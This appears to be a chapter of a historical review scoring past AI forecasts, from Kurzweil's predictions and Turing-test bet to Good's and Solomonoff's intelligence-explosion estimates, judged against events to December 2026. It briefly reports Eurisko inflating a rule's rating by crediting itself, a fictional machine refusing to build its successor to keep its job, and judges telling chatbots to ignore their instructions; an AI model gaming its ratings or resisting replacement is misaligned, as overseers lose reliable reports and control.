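The American Strategic Computing programme, which ended in 1993 after ten years, had one success and one failure among its targets for speech and vision. The speech researchers aimed to build systems that, by the early 1990s, could handle continuous speech from any speaker with a vocabulary of about 10,000 words. For transcription, laboratory systems met this target on time. By 1993 the best could transcribe newspaper sentences with a 20,000-word vocabulary, getting roughly one word in eight wrong. The speakers were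 reading aloud in quiet rooms, and the systems did not understand the words.

The programme's target for machine vision was a self-driving army vehicle that could plan a route and cross open country. The vehicle's best off-road run, in 1987, covered about 600 metres at 3 kilometres per hour, not long before DARPA dropped the project. In 2005, twelve years after the programme's deadline, a car from Stanford University drove itself 212 kilometres through the Mojave Desert. Its task was easier in one way, because the race organisers supplied the route.

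The speech researchers shared an agreed test, so they could try each new idea on the same recordings and knew every year how much the error rate had fallen. The vehicle teams had public demonstrations, which encouraged them to make the next one work on a road they already knew. This difference probably explains some of the gap, although driving across rough ground may have been the harder problem.

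### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil made far more dated predictions than anyone else in this period. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Several people have graded his predictions for 2009 and 2019.

In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), Kurzweil graded his own predictions for 2009. He counted 147 and marked 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong, so he rated 86% as correct or nearly so. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he had earlier divided the same material into 108 predictions and marked 89 of them "entirely correct".

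Stuart Armstrong recruited volunteers from LessWrong and a futurology forum on Reddit to grade the predictions independently. Eighteen people offered to help and nine did. Armstrong split the predictions into 172 statements and gave each volunteer a list in random order. The volunteers returned 531 assessments on a five-point scale. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) reports that 27% of the assessments were "true", 15% "weakly true", 14% "weakly false" and 32% "false", and that the volunteers could not decide on the other 11%.

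One volunteer graded all 172 statements, which made up about a third of the assessments, but averaging the nine volunteers' results by person rather than by assessment changed the figures by only about one point. A second group, working through the volunteering site Youtopia, was harsher. Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) gives their totals as 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. Their result deserves less weight because they chose which statements to grade and could see each other's answers.

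In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019, with 105 statements and 34 graders. The table puts the four gradings side by side.

| Grader | Year predicted | Statements | True or mostly true | False or mostly false | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% | 12% partly correct |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% | 11% undecided |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 171 | 30% | 57% | 13% undecided |
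| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 65% | 10% undecided |

Borderline cases cannot account for the gap between Kurzweil's ratings and those of the nine volunteers. If every "cannot decide" were counted as true, the share of statements the volunteers rated true would rise from 42% to 54%. Counting every "weakly false" as true as well would bring it to 68%, still well below Kurzweil's 86%. The volunteers judged about a third of the statements to be plainly false, while Kurzweil judged three to be.

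Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". A critic marked this false, but Kurzweil marked it true, pointing out that people carried phones in their shirt pockets and clipped small music players to their sleeves, and that some hearing aids and undergarments contained computers. He also argued that "personal computer" should cover any computer that serves one person, whatever shops call it.

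The volunteers' instructions ruled out this kind of defence. *Assessing Kurzweil* told them to give no credit for ambiguity and to ask whether someone who believed the prediction in 1999 could have profited from it. Someone who took the sentence literally and invested in jackets with built-in computers would probably have lost money. Investing in small portable devices would have been very profitable, but the sentence does not clearly predict them. A phone in a pocket is not embedded in clothing, so the critic seems right.

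Several of Kurzweil's other defences show only that a technology existed, when he had predicted that it would be common. The book said that people would commonly use a translating telephone for many pairs of languages, and he defended this by citing apps that had appeared in 2009, including one for Spanish and English. He also defended his prediction of displays that project images directly onto the eye by naming a few products, some of them military. That defence is fairer, because there he had predicted only that such displays would exist.

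The graders also divided the text differently. One volunteer marked the statement that intelligent roads were in use for long-distance travel as false and the next one, that local roads were still mostly conventional, as true. Armstrong's list counts these as one miss and one hit, although the second statement was hardly a prediction. Elsewhere the splitting lowers Kurzweil's score, because several statements can depend on one mistaken assumption and fail together. The 172 statements are therefore not independent tests.

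Leniency about dates explains little. Kurzweil excused predictions that he thought were only a few years away, but Armstrong also gave him until 2011.

The volunteers may have made mistakes too. A commenter on the results suggested that people tend to underestimate how far the latest technology has spread, which would push their answers towards "false". That could explain a few of their ratings. But other reviewers agreed more with the volunteers than with Kurzweil. According to The New Atlantis, Alex Knapp of *Forbes* found most of the 2009 predictions wrong. One of these was that advances in computing would bring continued economic expansion, and 2009 instead fell in the deepest American recession since the 1930s.

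The 42% figure is hard to judge because there is little to compare it with. Armstrong and colleagues call it impressive, since many of the statements were quite specific and a random guess about the state of the world in ten years would nearly always be wrong. The programmer Dan Luu, who has graded several futurists by his own rules, gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3%, but the two figures are not on the same scale. The gradings do clearly show that Kurzweil was a poor judge of his own record. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that readers should trust his trend lines more than his personal judgement.

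### How many of the misses came true later

Kurzweil's defenders often say that his predictions for 2009 had mostly come true by 2019. Nobody seems to have tested this by grading the 172 statements again. Some individual cases support the claim and others count against it.

Kurzweil's prediction of a translating telephone came true about fifteen years late. In 2024 Samsung began selling phones that translate calls as people speak, and Apple followed in 2025. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* noticed in 2020 that other software predictions, such as live captions and translation apps good enough for conversation, had come true only in the previous few years. Kurzweil's claim that most of the world's computation would go to neural networks and genetic algorithms by 2019 was premature, but by 2026 it was much closer to the truth for neural networks. Genetic algorithms, which improve programs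 by imitating natural selection, remain a minor technique.

Most of the predictions about physical devices are still false. The 34 graders agreed unanimously on only five of the 105 statements for 2019, and they rated all five false. Those five concern three-dimensional images in ordinary phone calls and virtual environments that people can touch, and none describes normal life in December 2026. Carbon nanotubes have not replaced silicon in computer chips either. In this sample, Kurzweil's predictions were more accurate about what programs would do than about the equipment people would own.

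Kurzweil predicted that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely by 2019. The 2020 pandemic made both predictions true for a while, but most pupils later went back to their classrooms. Armstrong, who was collecting the gradings during the pandemic, told the volunteers to judge the predictions against the world of 2019, not the possibly temporary situation around them.

A prediction that comes true late should earn only limited credit. Many of these predictions describe inventions that people will not give up once they have them, so the share that has come true can only rise with time, even if the forecaster had no sense of timing. One reader of the 2019 results gave a 15% chance that Kurzweil was basically right but ten years early, and a 25% chance that things were taking twice as long as he thought. If things take twice as long, his 2019 predictions should come true around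 2039 and his 2029 predictions around 2059, rather than each coming true ten years late.

### The Turing test and the bet

Kurzweil's best-known prediction for 2029 is that a computer will pass the Turing test, in which a person exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In 1950 Turing himself expected that in about fifty years an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. Two years later he said on the radio that it would be at least a hundred years before a machine could really pass.

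In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet against Kurzweil's date. *Bet 1* (2002), the entry on the Long Bets website, gives the stake as $20,000, which goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. Kapor thought people would be able to tell that a machine without a human body and life wasn't human, much as Dreyfus had argued. Kurzweil expected engineers to succeed by working out how the brain functions and copying it.

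Unlike most forecasts of the period, this one has detailed rules, which are set out in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002). Three judges each interview four candidates by text message, for two hours per candidate. One candidate is the computer and three are people. The computer must pass two tests:

- At least two of the three judges must take it for a human.
- Each judge ranks the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

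Even if the judges could not tell the candidates apart and ranked them at random, the computer would fail the ranking test about 44% of the time, because some candidate has to rank low. However, Kurzweil can try more than once. Either side may request a session before 2029 if they pay for it, though the foundation that runs the bet need not hold more than two of these early sessions.

Experiments since then have used much shorter conversations. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), 284 people played 1,023 games of up to five minutes. Each questioner talked to a person and a program at the same time, then guessed which was human. When the researchers instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person who used internet slang, questioners picked it as the human 73% of the time. With only a short instruction to seem human, it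 was picked 36% of the time. ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, was picked 23% of the time.

Jones and Bergen then ran fifteen-minute games with a newer model, GPT-5, which questioners took for the human 59% of the time. Participants recruited through the same online service took Meta's LLaMa-3.1 for the human 65% of the time in the short games and 56% in the long ones. A drop of that size could be chance, but it is also what we would expect if extra time helps the questioner.

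An experiment in New Zealand had the opposite result. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) set no time limit, and 36 of 37 questioners correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo. They suspect that short time limits explain the earlier passes. This seems doubtful, because their games lasted about 14 minutes on average, nearly the same as Jones and Bergen's long ones, and they found no link between game length and questioners' accuracy. The difference more likely came from the model and its instructions, since GPT-4-Turbo was an older system and the researchers had told it to answer in formal language.

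Language does not seem to be much of an obstacle. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) predicted that a model would have more trouble passing for a Finn in Finnish, but in 36 games the judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times.

Turing's 1950 forecast has therefore come true, about 25 years late. Kurzweil's is still open, because none of these experiments comes close to the conditions of his bet. The bet's two-hour interviews give a judge time to return to an earlier answer, ask for a long piece of reasoning, or try the tricks that worked best in Jones and Bergen's games, such as typing nonsense or telling the program to ignore its instructions. Only 12% of their games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, and careful judges would ask many more. But the models of late 2026 are far stronger than GPT-5, and a company could train one specially to win.

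If Kurzweil wins, he will have predicted the date correctly but not the method, since language models learned to converse from huge amounts of text rather than from a study of the brain. He has been careful about claiming victory. In 2014, the organisers of a contest announced that a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy had passed the test. Kurzweil disagreed and published a transcript of his own conversation with it, as *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports. He expected many dubious claims before a real pass.

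In October 2025, a group of 525 forecasters on the website Metaculus gave an 85% chance that a computer would pass the Turing Test under the bet's rules before 2030 (Barnett 2020, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*). The bet had no winner as of April 2026. The rules provide for a last session in 2029, and Kapor wins if no computer has passed by the end of that year.

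## Predictions of machines that design better machines

A machine able to design better machines could set off the intelligence explosion that Good described, whereas a program that plays chess well does nothing to speed up the invention of better chess programs. Between 1970 and 2000, several people predicted when this explosion would happen. The earliest dates came from Good, who had been guessing since the late 1950s.

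### What the argument needs

For Good's intelligence explosion to happen, someone must build a machine as able as the people who design machines, and that machine must be able to design a better one. The improvements must also keep coming quickly, or the result is only steady progress. Good discussed some of these steps much more than others.

Most of Good's 1965 paper concerns how to build the machine. He expected a very large artificial neural network, with millions of parts working at once, that people would teach with rewards and punishments, much as they teach a child. It would need to be fluent in ordinary language, but it could learn meanings for itself, so nobody would have to solve every problem of meaning beforehand. This describes the AI of 2026 better than most specialists did in the following twenty years, although Good also imagined tiny radio transmitters linking the artificial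 neurons.

The British computing pioneer B. V. Bowden said on television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that one costing twice as much would be ultraintelligent, though he gave no calculation. Doubling the cost now looks far too little. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4 took roughly seventy times as much computation to train as GPT-3, and it was clearly better but nowhere near ultraintelligent.

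Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine surpassed people at every intellectual activity, because designing machines is one of those activities. But a machine that designs better than people do may still be unable to improve much on itself. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, it could outdo every living engineer and still take decades to design its first successor. The only obstacle Good discussed came from a science fiction story, in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He answered that the machine could gradually rebuild itself instead.

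The 1965 paper doesn't estimate how fast the explosion would go, but *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), the text of a lecture Good gave at IBM in December 1958, is more specific. He thought a mechanical brain probably wouldn't be really useful until it was close to a "critical size", like a lump of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. People would then go very quickly from having no good machine to having many excellent ones. He valued early attempts to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers partly because they would lengthen this transition and give people a chance to adapt.

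### Good's dates

In the same lecture he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which is about 13 to 30 years, or between 1972 and 1989. The guess applied only if anyone built such a brain in the next 100 years, which he thought "odds on", meaning more likely than not.

The condition matters a good deal for scoring. Suppose he gave a 60% chance that the brain would arrive within the century, and a 70% chance that it would arrive within his range if it did. Then he gave only a 42% chance that it would arrive between 1972 and 1989, and a scorer in 1990 should not have penalized him much.

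By 1962 Good had dropped the range. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, he reasoned that evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, of which only a million were in human form. He concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's intelligence would cost many times more, and one with a baby Newton's intelligence only slightly more than that. People could then educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He guessed that this would happen in 1978, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.

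Good's 1965 statement that an ultraintelligent machine was more probable than not within the century is compatible with his 1962 estimate of 1978. He clearly postponed the date in 1970, when he wrote "c. 1994 ± 10", sixteen years later than his estimate of eight years before. The abstract of that paper, *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970), mentions an ultraintelligent machine "within a few decades" and suggests founding an association to deal with the dangers.

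The 1970 interval ran from 1984 to 2004, and it missed. How badly depends on what the ten years meant:

- If they were one standard deviation of a bell curve, he was giving the machine an 84% chance of existing by the end of the interval. His Brier score for that is 0.71, where 0.25 is the score for saying 50%.
- If they were two standard deviations, the chance was about 97.5% and the score is 0.95.
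- If the condition from 1959 still applied, at the 60% supposed above, the first of these chances falls to about 50% and the score to 0.25.

Without the condition, even the more forgiving bell curve gives less than a one in a thousand chance that no ultraintelligent machine would exist by the end of 2026. Stating that such a machine might not be built for a century would have avoided most of the loss.

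Good was also too early about hardware. In 1965 he wrote that large computers would "surely" run at a billion pulses per second by 1980. The first processors on general sale to reach that speed appeared in 2000.

### Crude systems that improve themselves

Good's explosion starts only when a machine rivals its designers, but Moravec thought that much weaker machines could begin the process. *Intelligent Machines* (Moravec, 1977), which reworks his 1976 essay, compares AI to flight. He wrote that with enough power even a shingle will fly, and that engineers learned most about the finer points of aerodynamics after they had some poor aeroplanes in the air.

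He expected faster computers to let researchers test methods that had been too slow to try. Faster computers would also improve existing tools, such as the programs that translate code into efficient machine instructions, or Macsyma, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology system that did algebra and calculus. Better tools would then speed up the research that improved them. In the meantime the programs would be "inefficient kludges busily contributing to their own improvement".

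Moravec's essay also predicted that machines able to think as well as people would begin to appear in ten years, or about 1987, if his hardware forecast was right and software kept pace. He thought software would get easier to write because big computers help programmers so much. After another 15 years, the machines would cost no more than a pocket calculator. Meanwhile, people would have put them to work as programmers and engineers on their own software and hardware, making each generation cleverer and cheaper than the last. Neither prediction came true by its date.

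The most ambitious attempt of the time to build a self-improving program was Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford before he turned to Cyc. It looked for new ideas using heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as examining the extreme cases of any concept that has proved useful. Lenat's earlier program, AM, had used similar rules to rediscover prime numbers, but it ran out of interesting ideas because its rules never changed. Eurisko could alter its own rules and keep the ones that worked.

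In 1981 Lenat used Eurisko to design a fleet for a national tournament of the war game *Traveller*. Most players relied on a few big ships, but Eurisko's fleet was a swarm of small, slow ones, and it won. Eurisko won again the next year under changed rules. Lenat, who had guided the program and filtered its ideas, gave himself about 60% of the credit.

Eurisko was worse at improving itself. One of its rules earned a very high rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something valuable. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) reports that Lenat had still not managed to get the program to devise good heuristics for itself, though he was optimistic. Newell and Simon had earlier failed to get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods. Lenat seems to have set no date for success, so his optimism can't be scored as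 a prediction. Still, Eurisko is useful evidence of how hard self-improvement is, since it could beat experts at a complicated game but made little progress on its own design.

### Solomonoff's equations

Ray Solomonoff, who had attended the Dartmouth workshop in 1956, tried to calculate the speed that Good had only asserted. He divided future progress into milestones and estimated the time between them. The last column of the table gives the status of each milestone in December 2026.

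| Milestone | Solomonoff's timing | Position |
|---|---|---|
| B: a general theory of problem solving | 1 to 50 years from 1985, most likely 2 to 25 | no agreed theory |
| C: a machine that can usefully work on improving itself | 5 to 10 years after B | reached, with people supervising |
| D: a machine that can read almost any English text and use what it learns | 5 to 10 years after B | reached |
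| E: problem solving near human level in chosen fields, such as mathematics | a few years after C and D | reached in mathematics |
| F: the capacity of the whole computer science community | about 10 years after E | not reached |
| G: many times that capacity | about 11 years after F | not reached |

His most likely dates for C and D work out to 1992 to 2020, and his outer limits to 1991 to 2045. Language models that read almost anything arrived around 2020, and models that do useful AI research followed a few years later. This is a respectable result, although a 54-year range was likely to include the right dates.

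Solomonoff was wrong about the order. He considered the general theory "the most critical bottleneck", but developers got past it by training large networks on text, without such a theory. He had allowed that something resembling milestone E might come first, but he had in mind a great many expert systems running on a very fast Japanese computer. He was right that a machine would have to learn English, because programming in every shade of meaning by hand was too big a job.

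He described the last stage with two equations. In them, *c* is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and *x* is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start. *R* is the yearly spending on artificial researchers, as a fraction of what it would cost at the start to match the whole human community.

- The community grows as fast as the money buys new members: d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*.
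- Computing gets cheaper in proportion to the number of people and machines working on it: d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*.

Solomonoff assumed that computing power per dollar doubles every four years when *c* is fixed at 1, so *A* = (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173. Combining the equations gives d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*. Because the growth rate depends on the square of *c*, the community reaches infinite size in a finite time. This takes 4.6 years if *R* = 1, 11 years if *R* = 0.1, and 21.5 years if *R* = 0.01, so spending a hundred times less delays it by only 17 years.

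Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would stop holding at some point, and predicted a community at least 100 times as large as the human one. He compared this to a whole century's inventions, from relativity to lasers and large computers, arriving in a single year.

To estimate a date, he put the 1985 hardware cost of one brain-equivalent machine at $10 million. Ten thousand of them, enough to match the computer scientists who mattered, would cost $100 billion. After forty years of falling prices they would cost $100 million, so he started the calculation in 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on gives *R* = 0.1 and puts the explosion in about 2036. It is too early to judge the prediction, but his milestones suggest a later date. E was reached in mathematics only in 2026, and adding his estimated gaps between milestones puts G in the late 2040s.

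Computing got cheaper much faster than he assumed, and the leading companies spend far more than the $10 million a year he assumed. He also assumed in his equations that the machines would be the equals of computer scientists in general. The explosion has not begun because they have not yet reached that level.

The second equation is the more doubtful one. It assumes that each researcher makes computing cheaper by the same percentage, however cheap it has already become. If each researcher instead added the same fixed amount of computing power per dollar, each further percentage point would be harder to gain. With the same starting rate and spending, the community would then be about four times its original size after 11 years, and it would never become infinite. The same money and machines can therefore produce an explosion or ordinary growth, depending on how fast ideas get harder to find.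 Solomonoff could base this assumption only on past progress, and he admitted that beyond the technologies already in sight "we only have a faith".

### Vinge's window and Yudkowsky's dates

In 1993 Vinge quoted Good at length and added routes to superhuman intelligence other than AI. He thought that large computer networks might "wake up", that close links with computers might make people superhumanly intelligent, or that biologists might improve the brain. He expected that the triggering event would probably surprise even the researchers responsible, who would think they had only been adjusting some settings.

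Vinge's prediction of greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 is hard to score because he allowed several routes to it. He thought that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test. If that counts as greater-than-human intelligence, the event happened before 2005. He also describes the essence of the Singularity as superhuman intelligence in one place and as the runaway that follows in another. A scorer in 2030 should look for the runaway, because a test of intelligence alone would lead to an argument about definitions.

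Vernor Vinge's "The Coming Technological Singularity" (1993) described what he expected to see if the runaway improvement he predicted did not happen. A minority at a 1992 workshop on thinking machines suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, in which case computers might be ten billion times too weak to match the brain. Hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the work of designing ever more complicated chips. The result would be very powerful machines but no runaway. The price-performance of hardware did improve more slowly after 2000, but it kept improving, and engineers automated much of the design work. By this test, the evidence so far favours his prediction.

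Yudkowsky put the idea most briefly in 1996, at the age of 17. He supposed that computing speed doubles every two years and asked what would happen once the researchers were programs running on the computers. Two years after they reach human level, their speed doubles. They now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that takes six months. The intervals 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on add up to four years, at which point the speed would be infinite.

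Solomonoff's version is more careful because it includes a budget. Yudkowsky assumed that only the speed of thought limits research, but a chip factory takes years to build however fast its designers think. His passage also counts time from the arrival of human-level AI without dating that arrival, so nobody can check it against the calendar. In 2001, just outside the period, the Singularity Institute, which he had helped to found, did give dates. It wrongly expected to take an AI past human level between 2005 and 2020, most probably around 2008 or 2010.

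| Forecast | What was to happen | By when | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1959 | a useful artificial brain, which designs a better one | 1972–1989, if within a century | miss |
| Good, 1962 | an intelligence explosion | 1978 | miss |
| Good, 1965 | an ultraintelligent machine | end of 2000 | miss |
| Good, 1970 | an ultraintelligent machine | 1984–2004 | miss |
| Moravec, 1977 | human-level machines, which people put to work on their own design | about 1987, if software kept pace | miss |
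| Solomonoff, 1985 | machines with many times the capacity of all computer scientists | about 2036 | open |
| Vinge, 1993 | greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 | open |
| Singularity Institute, 2001 | an AI that surpasses people | 2005–2020 | miss |

### How far the process had got by December 2026

By the mid-2020s, machines were helping to make their successors. In an early measurable case, Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve, a system that uses the company's Gemini models to write and test algorithms, had sped up a calculation used in training Gemini, cutting training time by 1%. This almost exactly matches Moravec's inefficient kludge, a program that makes a small contribution to its own improvement.

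Anthropic's figures suggest a much larger contribution since then. The company estimates that the share of its research and development that Claude led rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. But the estimate relies on ratings by the company's own models, and people supervised the work. Leading a task under supervision is a smaller role than deciding which tasks are worth doing, and two measurements six months apart are too few to extrapolate from.

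Even taken at face value, 26% implies a speedup far short of an intelligence explosion. If Claude's share of the work took no time and people's share took as long as before, the work would finish in 74% of the time, or about 1.35 times as fast. In Solomonoff's equations, this is equivalent to a community 1.35 times its human size, which would cut his four-year doubling time to about three years. The true effect could be smaller, because supervising Claude takes time, or larger, if Claude also does work that nobody would otherwise have attempted.

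Solomonoff's doubling time halves when the machines contribute as much as the people. Cotra's reported date for a similar research milestone is early 2030, at the end of Vinge's window. If she is right, the explosion Vinge predicted would have hardly any time to happen within that window.

Nobody has yet seen a machine design its successor without people choosing the goals and checking the results, and no machine matches its designers at everything they do. It is less clear whether AI has begun to speed up its own development. Effective computation for leading models was already growing very fast before AI did much of the research. AI is reaching Cotra's milestones early, which could be because it is improving itself or because the forecast was too slow.

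Good was wrong about the order of the steps. He expected machines to be of little use until they were close to the critical size, and to start designing machines only after they had surpassed people. Instead, programs became useful at chess, translation and coding one after another, and were doing a share of AI research while still weaker than their designers in some respects. By 2026 the transition he feared would be very short had lasted years, and the systems were already in wide use. Vinge's distinction between two kinds of superhuman mind fits the present better. He called a mind "weakly superhuman" if it was like a person's but ran much faster. He doubted that speed alone would produce deeper insight, just as a dog would not gain it by thinking for a thousand years. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem relied on their speed and their number, and found a solution that mathematicians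 had sought for generations.

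## How the predictions did as a group

The table lists the dated forecasts made between 1970 and 2000 and compares them with what had happened by December 2026. Forecasts of hardware parity come first, then those of particular skills, then those of human-level machines and anything beyond them. The horizon runs from the year of the forecast to the last date the forecaster allowed. In the last column, a plus sign means the forecast date was too early, and a minus sign means the event came before that date. The table omits Kurzweil's statements about 2009 and 2019 because there are nearly 300 of them, which would far outnumber everyone else's.

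| Forecast | Claim | Date due | Horizon (years) | Verdict | Error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 | brain's speed for $1 million | 1986 | 10 | miss | +18 at most |
| Moravec, 1978 | brain's speed for $10 million | about 2000 | 22 | hit | −2 |
| Moravec, 1978 | brain's speed for a year's salary | 1998 | 20 | miss | +10 at most |
| Moravec, 1988 | brain's speed for $10 million | before 2010 | 22 | hit | −6 |
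| Moravec, 1988 | brain's speed for $1,000 | by 2030 | 42 | hit | −13 |
| Moravec, 1998 | brain's speed for $1,000 | before 2030 | 32 | hit | −5 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | supercomputer at the brain's speed, low estimate | 2004–2008 | 10 | hit | 0 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | supercomputer at the brain's speed, high estimate | 2015–2024 | 26 | hit | 0 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | supercomputer at the brain's speed | about 2010 | 11 | miss | +3 |
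| Kurzweil, 1999 | brain's speed for $1,000 | about 2020 | 21 | miss | +6 so far |
| Fifth Generation, 1982 | dictation with 10,000 words | 1992 | 10 | miss | +5 |
| Fifth Generation, 1982 | translation with 90% accuracy | 1992 | 10 | miss | +24 |
| DARPA, 1983 | transcription with 10,000 words | 1993 | 10 | hit | 0 |
| DARPA, 1983 | self-driving cross-country vehicle | 1993 | 10 | miss | +12 |
| Lenat, 1986 | Cyc learns by reading | about 1995 | 9 | miss | +31 so far |
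| Kurzweil, 1990 | a computer beats the world chess champion | 1998 | 8 | hit | −1 |
| Hut, 1997 | a computer beats people at Go | 2097 or later | 100 | miss | −81 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | a computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | 30 | open | |
| Good, 1970 | ultraintelligent machine | 1984–2004 | 34 | miss | +22 so far |
| Moravec, 1977 | machines that think as well as people | about 1987 | 10 | miss | +39 so far |
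| McCarthy, 1977 | artificial intelligence | 1982–2477 | 500 | open | |
| Moravec, 1978 | "truly smart machines" | 2010 | 32 | miss | +16 so far |
| Jastrow, 1978 | ultra-intelligent machines | 1990s | 21 | miss | +27 so far |
| Solomonoff, 1985 | machines that far outdo all computer scientists | about 2036 | 51 | open | |
| Moravec, 1988 | robots with human intelligence are common | 2038 | 50 | open | |
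| Waltz, 1988 | human-level AI | about 2037 | 49 | open | |
| Vinge, 1993 | greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 | 37 | open | |
| Bostrom, 1998 | superhuman AI | by 2033 | 35 | open | |

Of the 28 forecasts, 21 are settled, and 8 of those were right. Six of the 10 settled forecasts about hardware were right, compared with 2 of the 7 about skills. All four settled forecasts of human-level or superhuman machines were wrong, which was inevitable because no such machine exists yet.

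How far ahead forecasters looked made surprisingly little difference to their accuracy. They were right 3 times out of 10 when they looked 11 years ahead or less, and 5 times out of 11 when they looked 20 years ahead or more. All five long-range successes concern hardware, and two of them were not due until 2030 and count as settled only because the machines came early. Without those two, the long-range record is 3 out of 9, about the same as the short-range one.

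Forecasters became more cautious about human-level machines. All four failed predictions were made in the 1970s, with deadlines 10 to 34 years away. After 1980, no forecaster in the table allowed less than 35 years.

Twelve of the thirteen misses predicted an event too early, and only Hut's remark about Go predicted one too late. Part of this imbalance comes from how people phrase forecasts. A prediction that something will happen "by 2030" is still correct if it happens sooner. For example, Moravec's 1988 date for the $1,000 computer was 13 years too late but counts as a hit, while DARPA's date for the vehicle was 12 years too early and counts as a miss.

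The 28 forecasts also come from only 13 sources. Moravec made nine of them, including four of the eight hits, and Kurzweil made four. The forecasting habits of a few people could therefore explain most of the pattern.

### The 1972 survey

A survey can include people who would never have published a prediction. The only expert survey of the 1970s that asked about human-level machines is the 1972 poll of 67 computer scientists. Donald Michie, one of the losers of the Levy bet, published its results in *Nature* in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973). According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself.

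The respondents estimated when machines would reach adult human-level intelligence, when the research would bring significant industrial benefits, and when it would contribute to the study of the brain. About half called the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs "negligible", and most of the others called it "substantial".

Michie put little weight on the answers as forecasts because, he wrote, nobody had an objective basis for predicting the rate of progress and he could only record subjective opinion. He thought primitive "working models", programs that could plan, recover from mistakes and learn from experience, were not very far off. He gave no date for bringing them up to human level.

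Muehlhauser gives the results as 27% for 20 years or less, 32% for 20 to 50 years and 42% for more than 50 years, which add up to 101% because of rounding. Suppose each share is treated as the group's probability. The group then gave a 27% chance of human-level machines by 1992 and a 59% chance by 2022. Neither date brought them, so the outcome is 0 both times:

- "By 1992" scores 0.27² = 0.07.
- "By 2022" scores 0.59² = 0.35.

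The first score is good. The second is worse than the 0.25 that anyone would get by answering 50%. The average, 0.21, is slightly better than that baseline, but it is weak evidence of skill because both questions are about the same event.

The shares are not really probabilities, however, because respondents ticked a box for their best guess without saying how confident they were. If all 67 had thought there was a 55% chance of human-level machines by 2022, all of them might have chosen a date before then, and the share would have been 100%. Suppose instead that the people who chose the earlier dates were 60% confident of human-level machines by 2022 and the rest were 30% confident. The group's average would then be about 48%, and its score would be 0.23 instead of 0.35.

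The answer boxes add more doubt. AI Impacts thinks there were only about five, with nothing between 20 and 50 years, so someone who expected human-level machines in 35 years had to choose 20 or 50. It is also unclear whether "50 years" meant "within 50 years", as Muehlhauser's ranges imply, or "about 50 years". If it meant "about 50 years", perhaps half of the people who ticked it expected the machines after 2022, which would lower the share for "by 2022" to about 43% and its score to 0.18.

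The Brier score also doesn't depend on how narrowly a forecast missed. The median respondent chose 50 years. If human-level machines arrived in 2029, about when Demis Hassabis expects them, that answer would be seven years short of the actual 57. None of the four failed forecasts of human-level machines in the table would come as close. But the score for 2022 would still be 0.35, the same as if the machines had taken another century.

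One remedy is to ask the same question about later years as well. At least 59% of the group must have predicted the machines by 2032, since that share includes everyone who chose an earlier date. If the machines exist by 2032, the group scores 0.17 or better on that question, and its average over the three questions is 0.20 or better. If they do not, it scores 0.35 or worse, and its average is 0.26 or worse. So a few years' difference in when the machines arrive determines whether the computer scientists of 1972 look slightly better or slightly worse than a coin flip.

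The 1972 predictions look better when compared with later surveys. In AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, the 1972 median of 50 years is the third longest of eleven surveys, and medians of 20 to 40 years were common after 2005. The difference may be partly because the 1972 survey had no answer option between 20 and 50 years.

### The Delphi study of 1973

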